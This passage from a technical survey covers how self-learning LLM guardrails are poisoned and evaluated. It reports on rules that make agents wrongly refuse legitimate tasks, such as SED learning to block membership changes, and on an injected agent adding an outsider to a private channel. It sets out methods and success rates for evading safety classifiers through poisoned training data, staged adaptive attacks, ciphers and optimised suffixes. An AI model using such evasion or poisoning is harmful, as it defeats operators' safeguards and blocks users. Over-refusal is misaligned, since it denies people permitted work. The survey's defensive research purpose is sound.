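*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for LLM agents, called SED. It searches a store in much the same way, but it isn't quite a guardrail in the sense used here, because it adds stored rules to the agent's own prompt instead of running a separate classifier.

After each task, an LLM judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, another LLM call turns the record into one or more policies, each stating when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. An organiser then files each policy in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. For each new task, SED selects three policies by cosine similarity and adds them to the agent's prompt, together with the general rules above them.

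SED made attacks much less successful. One adaptive jailbreak method succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended agent and 18% of the time with SED. But SED learns only from harmful episodes, so if a policy makes the agent refuse a legitimate request, nothing in the loop corrects the policy.

Other systems also learn from cases where they were too strict. Membrane updates its store when it wrongly refuses a request. HARD, an agent defence that Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, updates when legitimate tasks fail, and looks for the smallest change that fixes the observed failures.

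### Why an attacker might want more refusals

An attacker can benefit from a guardrail that refuses too much. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) presented attacks that exploit safeguards' false positives to block legitimate users. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, add that an attacker could target one subject or company, so that a chatbot stops answering questions about a competitor. Widespread false alarms may also force the operator to loosen the blocking threshold, which lets more real attacks through.

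An attacker can also deny service by making the guardrail use too much computing time. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies this attack, which can succeed even when the guardrail's verdict is correct. A test of false refusals won't detect it, so testers also need to measure response times.

### One poisoned episode

Noor and Jiang tested whether an attacker could make SED refuse legitimate requests (*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, November 2026). They used the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, where an agent reads messages and manages the members of chat channels. They hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, a 30-billion-parameter model called Nemotron, added the outsider. SED's judge correctly labelled the episode harmful, and SED learned from it.

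SED tended to learn that membership changes are themselves suspicious, when it should have learned to ignore changes that come from untrusted material.

Noor and Jiang then froze the store and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a user, in each of ten runs. When the store had learned from only one ordinary attack, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After the poisoned episode, it completed 18 of 50. Unrelated tasks still succeeded every time. The original attack failed in all 60 trials, so an operator who checked only whether SED still stopped attacks would not have noticed the problem.

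The five tasks in a run share the same learned rules, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to fifty. But the agent failed at least one legitimate task in all ten poisoned runs and in none of the clean ones. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, it completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first batch, and again failed at least one in every run. We can therefore be much more certain that poisoning reduces task completion than of how large the reduction is.

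One poisoned episode was enough to create the rule, and further ones didn't broaden it. As SED processed more harmless tasks, the success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in the store and still affected requests to add several people at once.

### Where the poisoning failed

SED learns only from attacks that work, so Noor and Jiang first used a Slack task and a banking task to check which agents would follow the hidden instruction.

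| Agent | Slack instruction followed | Banking instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted the attack in a separate banking test with 16 trials. No harmful episode occurred with these three models, so SED had nothing to learn from. The poisoning worked on gpt-oss-120b, but the effect was weaker and more variable because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

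The other three models' resistance is encouraging but limited evidence, because Nasr and colleagues' tests showed that models that resist fixed injections can still fail against an optimised search. Operators should also be careful about sharing one store between several agents, because an attack on the weakest agent could then affect the others.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all of them failed:

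- They tried to carry an attacker's instruction into a stored policy, but SED wrote a general defensive rule instead of copying the text.
- They added other policies to push a useful one out of the search results, but the useful one still ranked high.
- They supplied related policies in the hope that the organiser would merge them into an unsafe rule. It kept or strengthened the defensive rule.
- They planted false reports of harmful actions, such as fake audit logs, to fool the judge. It was right in all ten cases.
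- They split a harmful outcome into several steps that looked harmless. The judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

Samples of ten and three cases are too small to rule out an attack that works occasionally. The result for false reports still matters because if the judge had accepted them as true, an attacker could have poisoned SED without getting the agent to do anything harmful, and the resistant models would have been vulnerable too.

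### Wrong lessons without an attacker

SED can also learn the wrong lesson without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that its judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access. SED could then learn a rule against those actions. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

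Le and colleagues had already noticed the same problem in their own tests. Some harmless tasks included steps that look harmful in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge flagged these tasks, and the resulting policies blocked similar harmless ones. The agent's score on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 66.9% with no policies to 64.7% with a frozen set learned from attacks and 63.1% when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks.

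An attacker might exploit such errors by sending harmless requests that the judge tends to misread. This wouldn't require a successful injection, so it might also work against agents that resist injections. None of these studies tested it.

Membrane also becomes stricter as it learns. Choi and colleagues ran it on 12 streams of traffic, each with a type of attack that was new to it, and false refusals rose on 11 of them. The worst case was persuasion attacks on an agent, where the false refusal rate rose from 5% to 17% while the attack success rate fell from 74% to 35%. Nobody was trying to poison the store, so a tester can't attribute every rise in false refusals to poisoning.

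### Two partial remedies

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to keep SED's rules narrow. One follows Membrane's approach and gives SED a matching harmless example along with the attack, to show what should remain allowed.

The other is an automatic check for overly broad rules. Before SED stores a rule, a model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. The rule counts as too broad if it would block them, or if it covers actions such as adding or inviting people but makes no exception for the user's own requests. SED has up to two attempts to narrow a rule that fails the check, and each new version must still detect the original attack.

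| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Matching harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

The original attack still failed in all 60 trials under every poisoned condition. Neither remedy was clearly better overall, because each worked better on one of the two agents. The broadness check helped more with requests to add several people at once, which succeeded in 8 of 10 Nemotron runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the single harmless example. The broadness check also doesn't require anyone to choose an example by hand.

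Of the 25 rules that went through the check, 15 were already narrow enough, 9 became narrow and 1 stayed too broad. That one rule doesn't explain all the remaining refusals, because in some cases the agent refused even though the rule contained the right exception. A tester therefore has to check how the agent behaves with a rule as well as what the rule says.

Part of the check looks specifically for rules about adding people or granting access, so it may need changes for other kinds of actions. Noor and Jiang didn't test either remedy against an attacker who knew about it.

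### Poisoning a classifier through its training data

Huang and colleagues attacked a different kind of update loop, called Rapid Response, which they say Anthropic uses in its production safeguards. When a new jailbreak gets past the safety classifier, an LLM writes variations of it, and the operator fine-tunes the classifier on them. Rapid Response has no retrieval step, and what it learns is stored in the classifier's weights rather than in entries that a person can read or delete.

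The attacker submits working jailbreaks containing hidden instructions for the LLM that writes the variations to produce training examples of the attacker's choice. Huang and colleagues poisoned 18 of 900 submitted jailbreaks. Each led to three or four training examples, so at most about 60 of the 6,000 examples (1%) were poisoned.

In some tests, the attacker tried to get harmless queries blocked. The retrained classifier flagged 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions when the attacker targeted that format, and 98% of questions about professional law when the attacker targeted that subject. When the attacker targeted the word "ChatGPT", the classifier flagged 98% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude. Without poisoning, the rate for the targeted formats was about zero.

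In other tests, the attacker tried to get harmful requests through. This is harder because the attacker can influence only examples labelled unsafe. The poisoned examples were harmless texts with one topic removed, and the classifier apparently learned to treat that topic as a sign of safety. It then missed up to 96% of harmful requests that included a phrase on the topic. With another topic, it missed 87% after poisoning, compared with 6% without poisoning.

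The attack that gets harmless queries flagged depends heavily on its hidden instructions. Jailbreaks that merely mentioned the target word raised false alarms to only 6–9.5%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the LLM that writes the variations with one trained to resist injections, false alarms on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. They expect stronger injections to get past such models, since the ones they tested were fixed and handwritten.

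They also tried screening the submitted jailbreaks with another LLM. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, so a limit on submissions per account might prevent the attack.

### Which results apply to an example store?

The delivery method could work against any guardrail that uses an LLM to turn attacks into new entries, as Membrane does. The attempt to carry an instruction into SED's policies failed, which suggests that some of these LLMs will resist, but each guardrail needs to be tested separately.

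Attacks that cause false alarms on a chosen subject should also transfer from classifiers to retrieval-based guardrails. If harmless legal questions enter the store labelled "unsafe", later legal questions will probably retrieve them. Each example would have a more local effect than in a classifier, because it matters only when the search returns it. An attacker might be able to block a whole format, such as multiple-choice questions, if the encoder places texts with the same format close together.

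A store of rules is more vulnerable than a store of examples because a single rule can cover every request of a certain kind, as SED's rule about membership changes did. In this respect, a written rule generalises more like a trained classifier than like a stored example.

The 96% miss rate probably doesn't apply to guardrails that use a threshold or a vote, because their search has no weights that could learn to associate a topic with safety. Adding an unsafe entry also can't lower the score that is compared with a threshold, or the unsafe neighbours' share of a vote. Class-RAG is a possible exception, because irrelevant unsafe entries could push relevant ones out of the two places it reserves for unsafe examples.

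The risk of missed attacks returns if the operator also fine-tunes the verdict model on material from the store. Deleting the poisoned entries then doesn't undo the damage, because the model has already learned from them.

### Comparing admission controls

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with stricter controls. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used the system in production since April 2026. Like Rapid Response, it retrains a classifier and doesn't use an example store when judging requests, but an operator could use the same controls to decide which examples enter a store.

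To find new kinds of harmful content, Sangfor's system groups similar messages that are unusually far from its training data. It sends only groups of at least 30 messages to Sangfor's security team. For a new jailbreak technique, the team itself collects at least 30 examples. In both cases, a person must confirm the threat before the system learns from it.

LLMs then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones. The retrained version goes live only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The system always retrains from the original base model, so the team can discard a bad update completely.

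Updates can be fairly fast even with human confirmation. People spend about two hours on each threat, and the whole update takes 16 to 24 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

Ming and colleagues say the human check keeps the loop "hard to poison", but report no poisoning test. The check should stop made-up attacks and many of the judge's false alarms. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the poisoning of SED, because that episode was a genuine attack and a careful reviewer would have confirmed it. The mistake came afterwards, when SED turned the attack into a rule. A person therefore needs to review what the guardrail has learned as well as the incident it learned from.

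| Control | What it should stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation of the incident | False reports, harmless requests that a judge misread | Genuine attacks that lead to a bad rule |
| Minimum cluster size | Lessons from a single episode | An attacker who sends enough similar messages |
| Paired harmless examples | Rules that also cover similar harmless requests | Harmless requests unlike any of the pairs |
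| Broadness check | Rules that block legitimate requests | Narrow rules that the model applies too widely |
| Tests before release | Errors on the test queries | Errors on queries the tests don't cover |

Paired harmless examples have the best evidence. When Choi and colleagues removed paired learning from Membrane, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. Attack success also rose slightly, so pairing reduced false refusals without making attacks more successful. However, the harmless examples in these tests came from prepared datasets. In live use, someone or something has to supply a good match for each new attack.

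A minimum cluster size would have blocked the single poisoned episode that misled SED. It gives much less protection if one person can open several accounts, so the minimum should count independent sources instead of messages. Any minimum also delays the response to rare attacks.

Signatures add little protection here, because the guardrail's own software signs the entry. In tests of agent memory reported in *SMSR* (2026), attackers with valid credentials succeeded 37.8% of the time despite signature checks and an additional defence.

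An operator can also collect updates and review them in batches, keeping the store frozen between reviews. In one test by Le and colleagues, an adaptive attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning. The frozen version therefore achieved more than two-thirds of the reduction in attack success that continued learning did.

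### What to measure before and after an update

A tester should save a copy of the store before each update and run the same queries on the old and new versions. If the operator has also retrained a model, the comparison has to include the old and new models. The queries should include:

- the attack that prompted the update, along with reworded versions of it
- earlier attacks, to check that the guardrail still blocks them
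- harmless requests for the same kind of action or on the same subject as the attack
- unrelated harmless requests

Evaluators should report results for each group separately, because an average can hide a targeted attack. Suppose requests to change a channel's members make up 1% of harmless traffic. If success on them falls from 100% to 36%, as it did with SED, the overall false refusal rate rises by only 0.64 percentage points.

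The tester should also record how often the search returns the new entry for harmless queries and compare the verdicts with and without it. This shows whether the new entry causes the refusals.

A poisoning test needs a control in which the guardrail learns from an ordinary attack, since normal learning can also raise false refusals. The tester should repeat the learning step several times from the same saved store, because the model may write a narrow rule in one run and a broad one in another. As with direct insertion, the tester should report separately how many poisoning attempts produced a new entry.

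Each version also needs to be compared with a fixed earlier version, not just the previous one. Sangfor's rule allows a drop of up to 5 points on an earlier threat in each round, so six rounds could in principle lower the score by 30 points without failing a check. Sangfor's own scores hardly fell over six rounds, but an attacker who can trigger updates could try to cause many small drops.

Finally, the tester should repeat the measurements after a period of normal use, then delete the poisoned entry and measure again. If the refusals continue after the deletion, the wrong lesson has spread to other entries or to the model's weights.

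## How is a test against an informed attacker built?

Most experiments described so far test one weakness at a time, such as how far a query's embedding can move or how a planted entry changes the verdict. A real attack must get past every part of the guardrail with a single text and still make the chatbot produce something harmful. To find out how often such attacks succeed, a tester writes down the claim and the attacker profile, measures the system without its guardrail, tests the guardrail's parts separately, and then attacks the whole system.

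### Write down the claim

Before starting, the tester should record the attacker profile and attack budget described earlier, the harmful requests, and what would count as a harmful answer to each.

The tester also has to set the blocking threshold, which determines the false refusal rate. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested chains of safety classifiers, tuning each chain to refuse 15% of a set of harmless queries. They acknowledge that this rate is too high for most products, so their tests favoured the defence.

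If the guardrail learns while in use, the tester should run the main test on a frozen copy of the example store. Otherwise the guardrail may store early attacks, and the result will depend on the order of the attacks. A second run with learning switched on shows how much learning helps.

The tester should develop the attack on one group of requests and measure it on another. During the final measurement, the attack can still adapt to each request within its budget, as a real attacker would, but the tester no longer changes the method.

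Rebuilding a guardrail for testing can take longer than attacking it. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who examined image defences from ICLR 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Developers can save testers this work by supplying one command that runs the complete guardrail on a single input.

### Measure the system without the guardrail

The tester first sends the original requests to the chatbot without the guardrail. If the chatbot refuses 90% of them, the guardrail may contribute little to a low attack success rate in later tests.

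The tester then turns the guardrail on and sends the same requests unaltered, because the guardrail may miss some even without an attack. If it misses half of them and an attack gets 80% of the other half through, 90% of the requests get past the guardrail in total, so reporting only the 80% would be misleading.

Evaluators also need to run each adapted attack against the chatbot alone, because the changes that hide an attack can weaken it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a training-data filter rather than a guardrail. The filter, also called TraceGuard, removes poisoned image-text pairs. Against one attack in its original form, it removed all the poisoned pairs. When an attacker who knew how the filter worked changed both the images and the wording, it removed only 1% of them. But with no filter in place, those changes cut the attack's success rate from 87% to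 8%.

Detection results alone would have led a tester to conclude that TraceGuard failed completely, while the final success rate alone might have led them to credit the filter with stopping an attack that hardly worked anyway.

Evading the filter doesn't always weaken an attack this much. When a different attack used two alternative wordings, the filter removed only 13% of the poisoned pairs, down from 100%. Without the filter, the adapted attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 26% for the original, a difference well within the variation between training runs. With the filter, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 1.6% to 16.5%. A developer therefore has to measure whether evasion weakens each attack.

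### Test the parts separately

To test the encoder, the tester rewords harmful requests and measures how far their similarity to the stored attacks falls. To test retrieval, the tester records which entries the search returns for each version and checks whether they still include the relevant unsafe ones. The retrieval-replacement experiment described earlier tests the verdict model.

These tests show which part of a defence fails, and so what to repair. They can also reveal that a defence with several layers depends on only one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence for chatbots that search documents. The defence cut the success rate of an existing poisoning attack from 79% to 1%, but the first layer produced the whole reduction. An attacker who left out one part of the planted text got all 500 documents past that layer, and the other two layers gave no protection.

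### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

With white-box access, a tester may want to use a gradient to find out which changes to a query would make the verdict safer. Top-k retrieval makes this difficult. In the notation used earlier, the verdict is V(x, R(x)), so the query x affects it in two ways:

change in verdict = direct effect of the new wording + effect of any change in the retrieved entries

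Most small changes to the query leave the retrieved entries the same, so the second term is usually zero. Suppose the search returns only the most similar entry. A stored attack has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and a harmless entry has 0.78, so the search returns the attack. A small rewording changes these scores to 0.795 and 0.785. The search still returns the attack, so retrieval doesn't change the verdict. The query is now halfway to the point where the search would return the harmless entry instead, but the gradient doesn't reflect this.

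A gradient attack on such a guardrail uses only the wording's direct effect on the verdict model. If the attack fails, the retrieval step may be robust, or the gradient may not have captured that step's effect, as with the obfuscated gradients described earlier.

One solution is a smooth approximation, like the one Sitawarin and Wagner used for votes. Instead of returning one entry, the approximated search gives every entry i a weight that depends on its similarity score sᵢ:

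wᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(sⱼ/T) over all entries j)

smoothed verdict = sum of wᵢ · V(x, dᵢ) over all entries

Here dᵢ is the entry, and T controls how smooth the approximation is. With only these two entries and T = 0.1, the stored attack's weight falls from 0.55 to 0.52 after the small rewording. The smoothed verdict changes too, so the tester has a direction to follow. A smaller T matches the real search more closely but brings back the flat regions.

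The smoothed version is only a tool for finding candidates, and the tester still has to check each one on the real guardrail.

### Searching without a gradient

A score-based search, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, needs no gradient. For a guardrail with a retrieval step, the tester can score the retrieved results as well as the verdict, so that a query counts as progress when it nearly drops an unsafe neighbour from those results.

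*RAGSentinel* (2026) used a simple form of this approach to test a filter for retrieved documents. The attackers knew every step of the filter but not which encoder it used, so they simulated the filter with a public encoder. For each question, they generated 50 poisoned documents with an existing method and chose the one most likely to evade the filter. This takes little effort, but it can only find attacks among those 50 documents, none of which was written with this filter in mind. A stronger test would use the simulated filter's scores to write new candidates.

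Human testers can find approaches that a search would miss, especially if they have the full design. But McKenzie and colleagues warn that human testing with a time limit could severely overestimate a system's security. Even if testers find no successful attack in a few days, a patient attacker might still find one.

Understanding why the defence might fail matters more than the choice of attack method. Tramèr and colleagues first read each defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses. They then chose a quantity for the attack to optimise and how to optimise it, and revised both after each attempt. A tester can do the same here. For instance, if the attack changes the retrieved entries but not the label, the next version should target the verdict model.

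### Count only joint successes

An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the request gets past the guardrail and still obtains the harmful result. Let h be the original harmful request, x the text the attacker sends, G the guardrail, M the chatbot and J a grader. The attacker succeeds on h if, within the attack budget, they find a single x for which

G(x) = safe, and J(h, M(x)) = harmful

An attack succeeds only if the same wording x both passes the guardrail and gets the chatbot to comply. If a guardrail also checks the chatbot's answers, the answer has to pass too.

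The grader compares the answer with h, not with x. Otherwise an attacker could turn a request for a weapon into a question about museum displays, get a correct answer, and count it as a success. McKenzie and colleagues use this rule and count only answers that their grader gives the highest score for harm. Before grading, they also remove any text meant to fool the output classifier, because it might fool the grader too.

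Suppose a tester sends 200 adapted requests through a guardrail and a chatbot, with these invented results:

| Stage | Requests that reach it | Requests that get past it | Conditional rate | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search fails to return the relevant unsafe examples | 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Verdict model labels the request safe | 120 | 48 | 40% | 24% |
| Chatbot gives the harmful answer | 48 | 24 | 50% | 12% |

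The end-to-end success rate is 24/200, or 12%, which equals 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5. The rates can be multiplied because each one covers only the requests that got past the previous stage. The example assumes that the verdict model blocks the 80 requests for which the search still works. A real test has to send those requests to the verdict model too, because it may misjudge some of them.

### Rates from different requests don't multiply

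Now suppose the tester measures the verdict model separately, by giving it 200 new requests along with misleading examples. The model labels 40% of the requests safe. The tester multiplies as before and again gets 12%, but this figure may be wrong.

Say that half the requests in each set are vague and half are specific. The attack defeats the search on 90% of the vague requests and 30% of the specific ones, which averages 60%. The verdict model is fooled by 10% of the vague requests and 70% of the specific ones, which averages 40%. Among 100 requests of each kind, the number that get past both stages is

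100 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 9 + 21 = 30

If the chatbot answers half of these, the true success rate is 15/200, or 7.5%. If instead the vague requests get past the verdict model 70% of the time and the specific ones 10%, 66 requests get past both stages and the true rate is 16.5%, even though the averages are the same in both cases.

The possible error is even larger if the evaluator doesn't know how the failures overlap. With overall rates of 60%, 40% and 50%, the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0%, if no request gets past all three stages, to 40%, if every request that gets past the verdict model also gets past the other two.

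Readers can make this mistake when interpreting published results. Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on jailbreak prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from a chatbot. Its input check missed 13.7% of the prompts, and its output check caught 15.9% of those the input check missed. Together, the two checks therefore missed 13.7% × 84.1%, or 11.5%, which agrees with the reported overall detection rate of 88.5%.

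They also tested AutoDefense, which checks only outputs, and it caught 47.3% of the prompts. That rate covers all the prompts, including many that GuardrailAgent's input check would have stopped, and the remaining prompts may be harder for AutoDefense to catch. Combining the two checks could therefore let through more than the 7.2% given by multiplying their miss rates (13.7% × 52.7%). If AutoDefense caught only 15.9% of the remaining prompts, as GuardrailAgent's output check did, 11.5% would get through.

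### Attacks developed stage by stage

An attacker can develop a separate attack on each stage and then combine them. McKenzie and colleagues tried this on a chatbot protected by an input classifier and an output classifier, neither of which had a retrieval step. They used ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent purpose.

An existing attack that rewords requests persuasively had a success rate of 0%, even with 40 attempts per request. McKenzie and colleagues kept that attack for the chatbot and added texts optimised against each classifier. The researchers could see only whether each attempt passed and, if not, which stage had blocked it. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. The optimisation took 507 hours on a high-end GPU.

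They also developed an attack on a stand-in system and transferred it to the real one, where it worked on 33% of the requests. This took only 15 GPU-hours. To save time, they chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual classifiers, so an attacker without that access wouldn't get quite the same result.

The stages interfered with each other. Against the chatbot alone, the combined attack did worse than the persuasive rewording by itself, because the added text made some answers less useful. McKenzie and colleagues took four combinations to the final test, and their success rates varied even though each part had worked separately. A tester therefore needs attacks on each part that also work in combination. An attack optimised for all the parts at once might do better than 71%.

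This result shows that an attack success rate of 0% with a reused attack can rise to 71% once someone targets the defence, but it doesn't give a rate for guardrails with a retrieval step. An operator can make stage-by-stage attacks harder by using the same refusal for every stage and hiding differences in response time. The tester should then give the attacker the same feedback the real system would.

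### Keep some kinds of attack out of development

A defence may do well in a test only because its developers built it with similar attacks. Kanwat (2026) measured this in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* by setting aside some attack families, which are groups of attacks with the same structure but different wording.

The attacks add text to a harmful request so that the guard classifies a harmless passage instead. Kanwat tested them on Shieldstral, a small open safety classifier, and compared three defences. One flags suspicious formatting, one splits the input into segments and classifies each, and one retrains the guard. The table shows how often attacks got past each defence, counting only requests that the guard flags when no attack text is added.

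| Defence | Families available during development | Held-out families, new wording | Search guided by the guard's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 75.0% | 50 of 50 |
| Formatting detector | 0% | 23.2% | Not tested |
| Judging each segment | 0% | 23.4% | Not tested |
| Retrained guard | 1.0–1.8% | 0.8–1.6% | 47 of 50 |

The two simpler defences looked perfect on the familiar families. Nearly all their failures on the held-out families came from two that used languages missing from the defences' pattern list. One of these got past the formatting detector 97% of the time. The 23% average therefore depends mostly on how many such families Kanwat included. A developer could lower it by adding a few patterns without making the defence much more general.

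The retrained guard did as well on the held-out attack families as on the familiar ones, but a search limited to 300 guard calls per request found attacks that got past it on 47 of 50 requests. In 34 of those 47 cases, the successful attack put its text in a position that only 162 of 10,000 attacked training examples had used. The held-out families had new formatting, languages and wording, but they all put the text in the usual position, so they did not test whether the guard could generalize to other positions.

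Held-out families are a useful addition to an adaptive attack but can't replace one, because the tester chooses what to vary between families and an attacker may vary something else. For a guardrail with a retrieval step, the held-out set should include new ways of changing the retrieved entries as well as new jailbreak wording.

Kanwat also ran a gradient attack, which beat the retrained guard on all 20 requests tried. This is good evidence of a weakness, although a failed gradient attack would have been little evidence of robustness. Counting a request as beaten if any of the attacks worked raised the total from 47 to 49 of 50. Carlini and colleagues recommend this count because an attacker can use whichever method works on each request. None of these successes meets the joint rule, because Kanwat measured only whether the guard passed the text. The success rates are therefore an upper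 limit on how often a chatbot would have given a harmful answer.

### Check that the attack itself works

A low attack success rate can come from a good guardrail or a weak attack. Several checks help tell these apart, although a weak attack can pass all of them.

**The attack should work on an easy target.** If it can't beat a deliberately weak guardrail, its failure against a better one doesn't show that the better one is robust. Kanwat's score-guided search passed this check by beating the original guard on all 50 requests. If a guardrail uses random choices, the tester should also try the attack with those choices fixed. Carlini and colleagues say an attack that still fails is probably faulty.

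**Success should not fall as the budget grows**, because a larger budget includes everything a smaller one allows. If success falls by more than chance could explain, the attack or the test code probably has an error. If success is still rising when the budget doubles, the attack hasn't reached its limit and the result understates the danger. In one of Kanwat's experiments, the search added only ordinary harmless text to each request. The first text it tried got 6% of requests past the retrained guard, and the best of up to 300 got 52% past.

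A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, since the attacker knows more. The tester should check this for each request, because the two attacks can have the same average success rate even when only the black-box attack succeeds on some requests.

Chang and colleagues' adaptive test of GuardrailAgent fails this check. They replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until each prompt's similarity to the stored prompts fell below the threshold. Of the 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the prompt store, 48 got past the whole input check, and 20 jailbroke the chatbot. That is a success rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the unchanged prompts.

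Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording may have removed features that made the jailbreaks effective. That is plausible, but an informed attacker could send the original whenever it works better. Such an attacker's success rate is at least 4.9%, and would be about 6.3% if no prompt succeeded in both versions. The search also stopped as soon as the similarity was low enough, without trying to pass the later stages. A better test would continue until the prompt met the joint success rule or the budget ran out.

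**The tester should be able to explain the effect of switching retrieval off.** The tester runs the original and adapted requests with retrieval on, then again with no retrieved examples. The invented results below show the share of harmful requests that the guardrail labels safe.

| Original requests, search on / off | Adapted requests, search on / off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 25% | 25% / 25% | The attack removes the benefit of retrieval |
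| 5% / 25% | 60% / 25% | The attack brings in examples that mislead the verdict model |
| 5% / 25% | 60% / 60% | The attack works on the verdict model directly |
| 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | The verdict model ignores the examples, or the test code doesn't pass them on |

In the third case, a better encoder or a cleaner store wouldn't help, even if the tester designed the attack to manipulate retrieval. Kanwat found something similar by removing the feature that the attack was supposed to exploit. Ordinary harmless text alone beat the retrained guard on 26 of the 47 requests where the full search had succeeded, so repairing the original weakness would have left those 26 exposed.

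## Which numbers should be reported, and how many trials do they need?

A single average can mislead. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails without a retrieval step on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

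Those two figures aren't directly comparable either, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything therefore does well on the public set and badly on the new one. Young's totals allow an estimate for harmful prompts alone, given below as ranges that cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
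|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but Llama Guard's almost disappears, because it missed nearly 80% of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen them in training, but can't prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder, because they present harmful requests as ordinary professional ones.

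Miss rates varied widely by type of prompt. On average, the ten guardrails missed 87% of the new prompts disguised as business requests and 74% of those disguised as research. For the categories in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, they missed between 8% and 24%.

Two guardrails answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of cases. Testers should count these outputs separately, because the operator's code determines whether the request goes through.

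### The minimum report

A success here means that one text both passes the guardrail and gets the harmful answer. A report should give at least:

- the attack success rate at a fixed false refusal rate
- the success rate at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per request
- the worst case per request, meaning the share of requests on which at least one of the attacks succeeded
- separate results for each category of harm and type of attack, with the number of requests in each
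- how often the attack removed relevant entries from the search results, and how often the verdict changed
- how often an attacker can get harmless requests blocked

Retrieval and verdict figures are most useful when combined. Suppose a tester rewords 200 requests that the guardrail normally blocks, and the retrieval step no longer returns the relevant entries for 120 of them. If the verdict changes for 48 of those 120 (40%) but only 4 of the other 80 (5%), losing the entries probably matters. If it changes for 40% of each group, the new wording is probably affecting the verdict model directly.

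A poisoning test also needs a dose-response curve, which shows the attack's success at, say, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 planted entries near the target query. Testing only one number of entries can miss a sudden change. The 9–2 vote described earlier holds after three insertions but may flip after a fourth. In Membrane's white-box poisoning test, false refusals rose more steadily.

The tester should plot results for untargeted queries on the same graph, to show whether the damage is confined to the target.

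### Fifteen guardrails, attack by attack

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, altered 100 very unsafe prompts in many ways and tested them on fifteen models. The table shows the share of prompts that three of the guardrails missed. Where an attack has several variants, a prompt counts as missed if any variant worked.

| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
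|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Typing errors | 20% | 5% | 48% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Euphemisms and hints | 32% | 6% | 49% |
| Ciphers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public jailbreak templates | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Nested fiction | 15% | 2% | 33% |
| Nested fiction, reworded template | 68% | 52% | 80% |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| Optimised suffix of one token | 54% | 13% | 61% |
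| Optimised suffix of four tokens | 100% | 98% | 97% |

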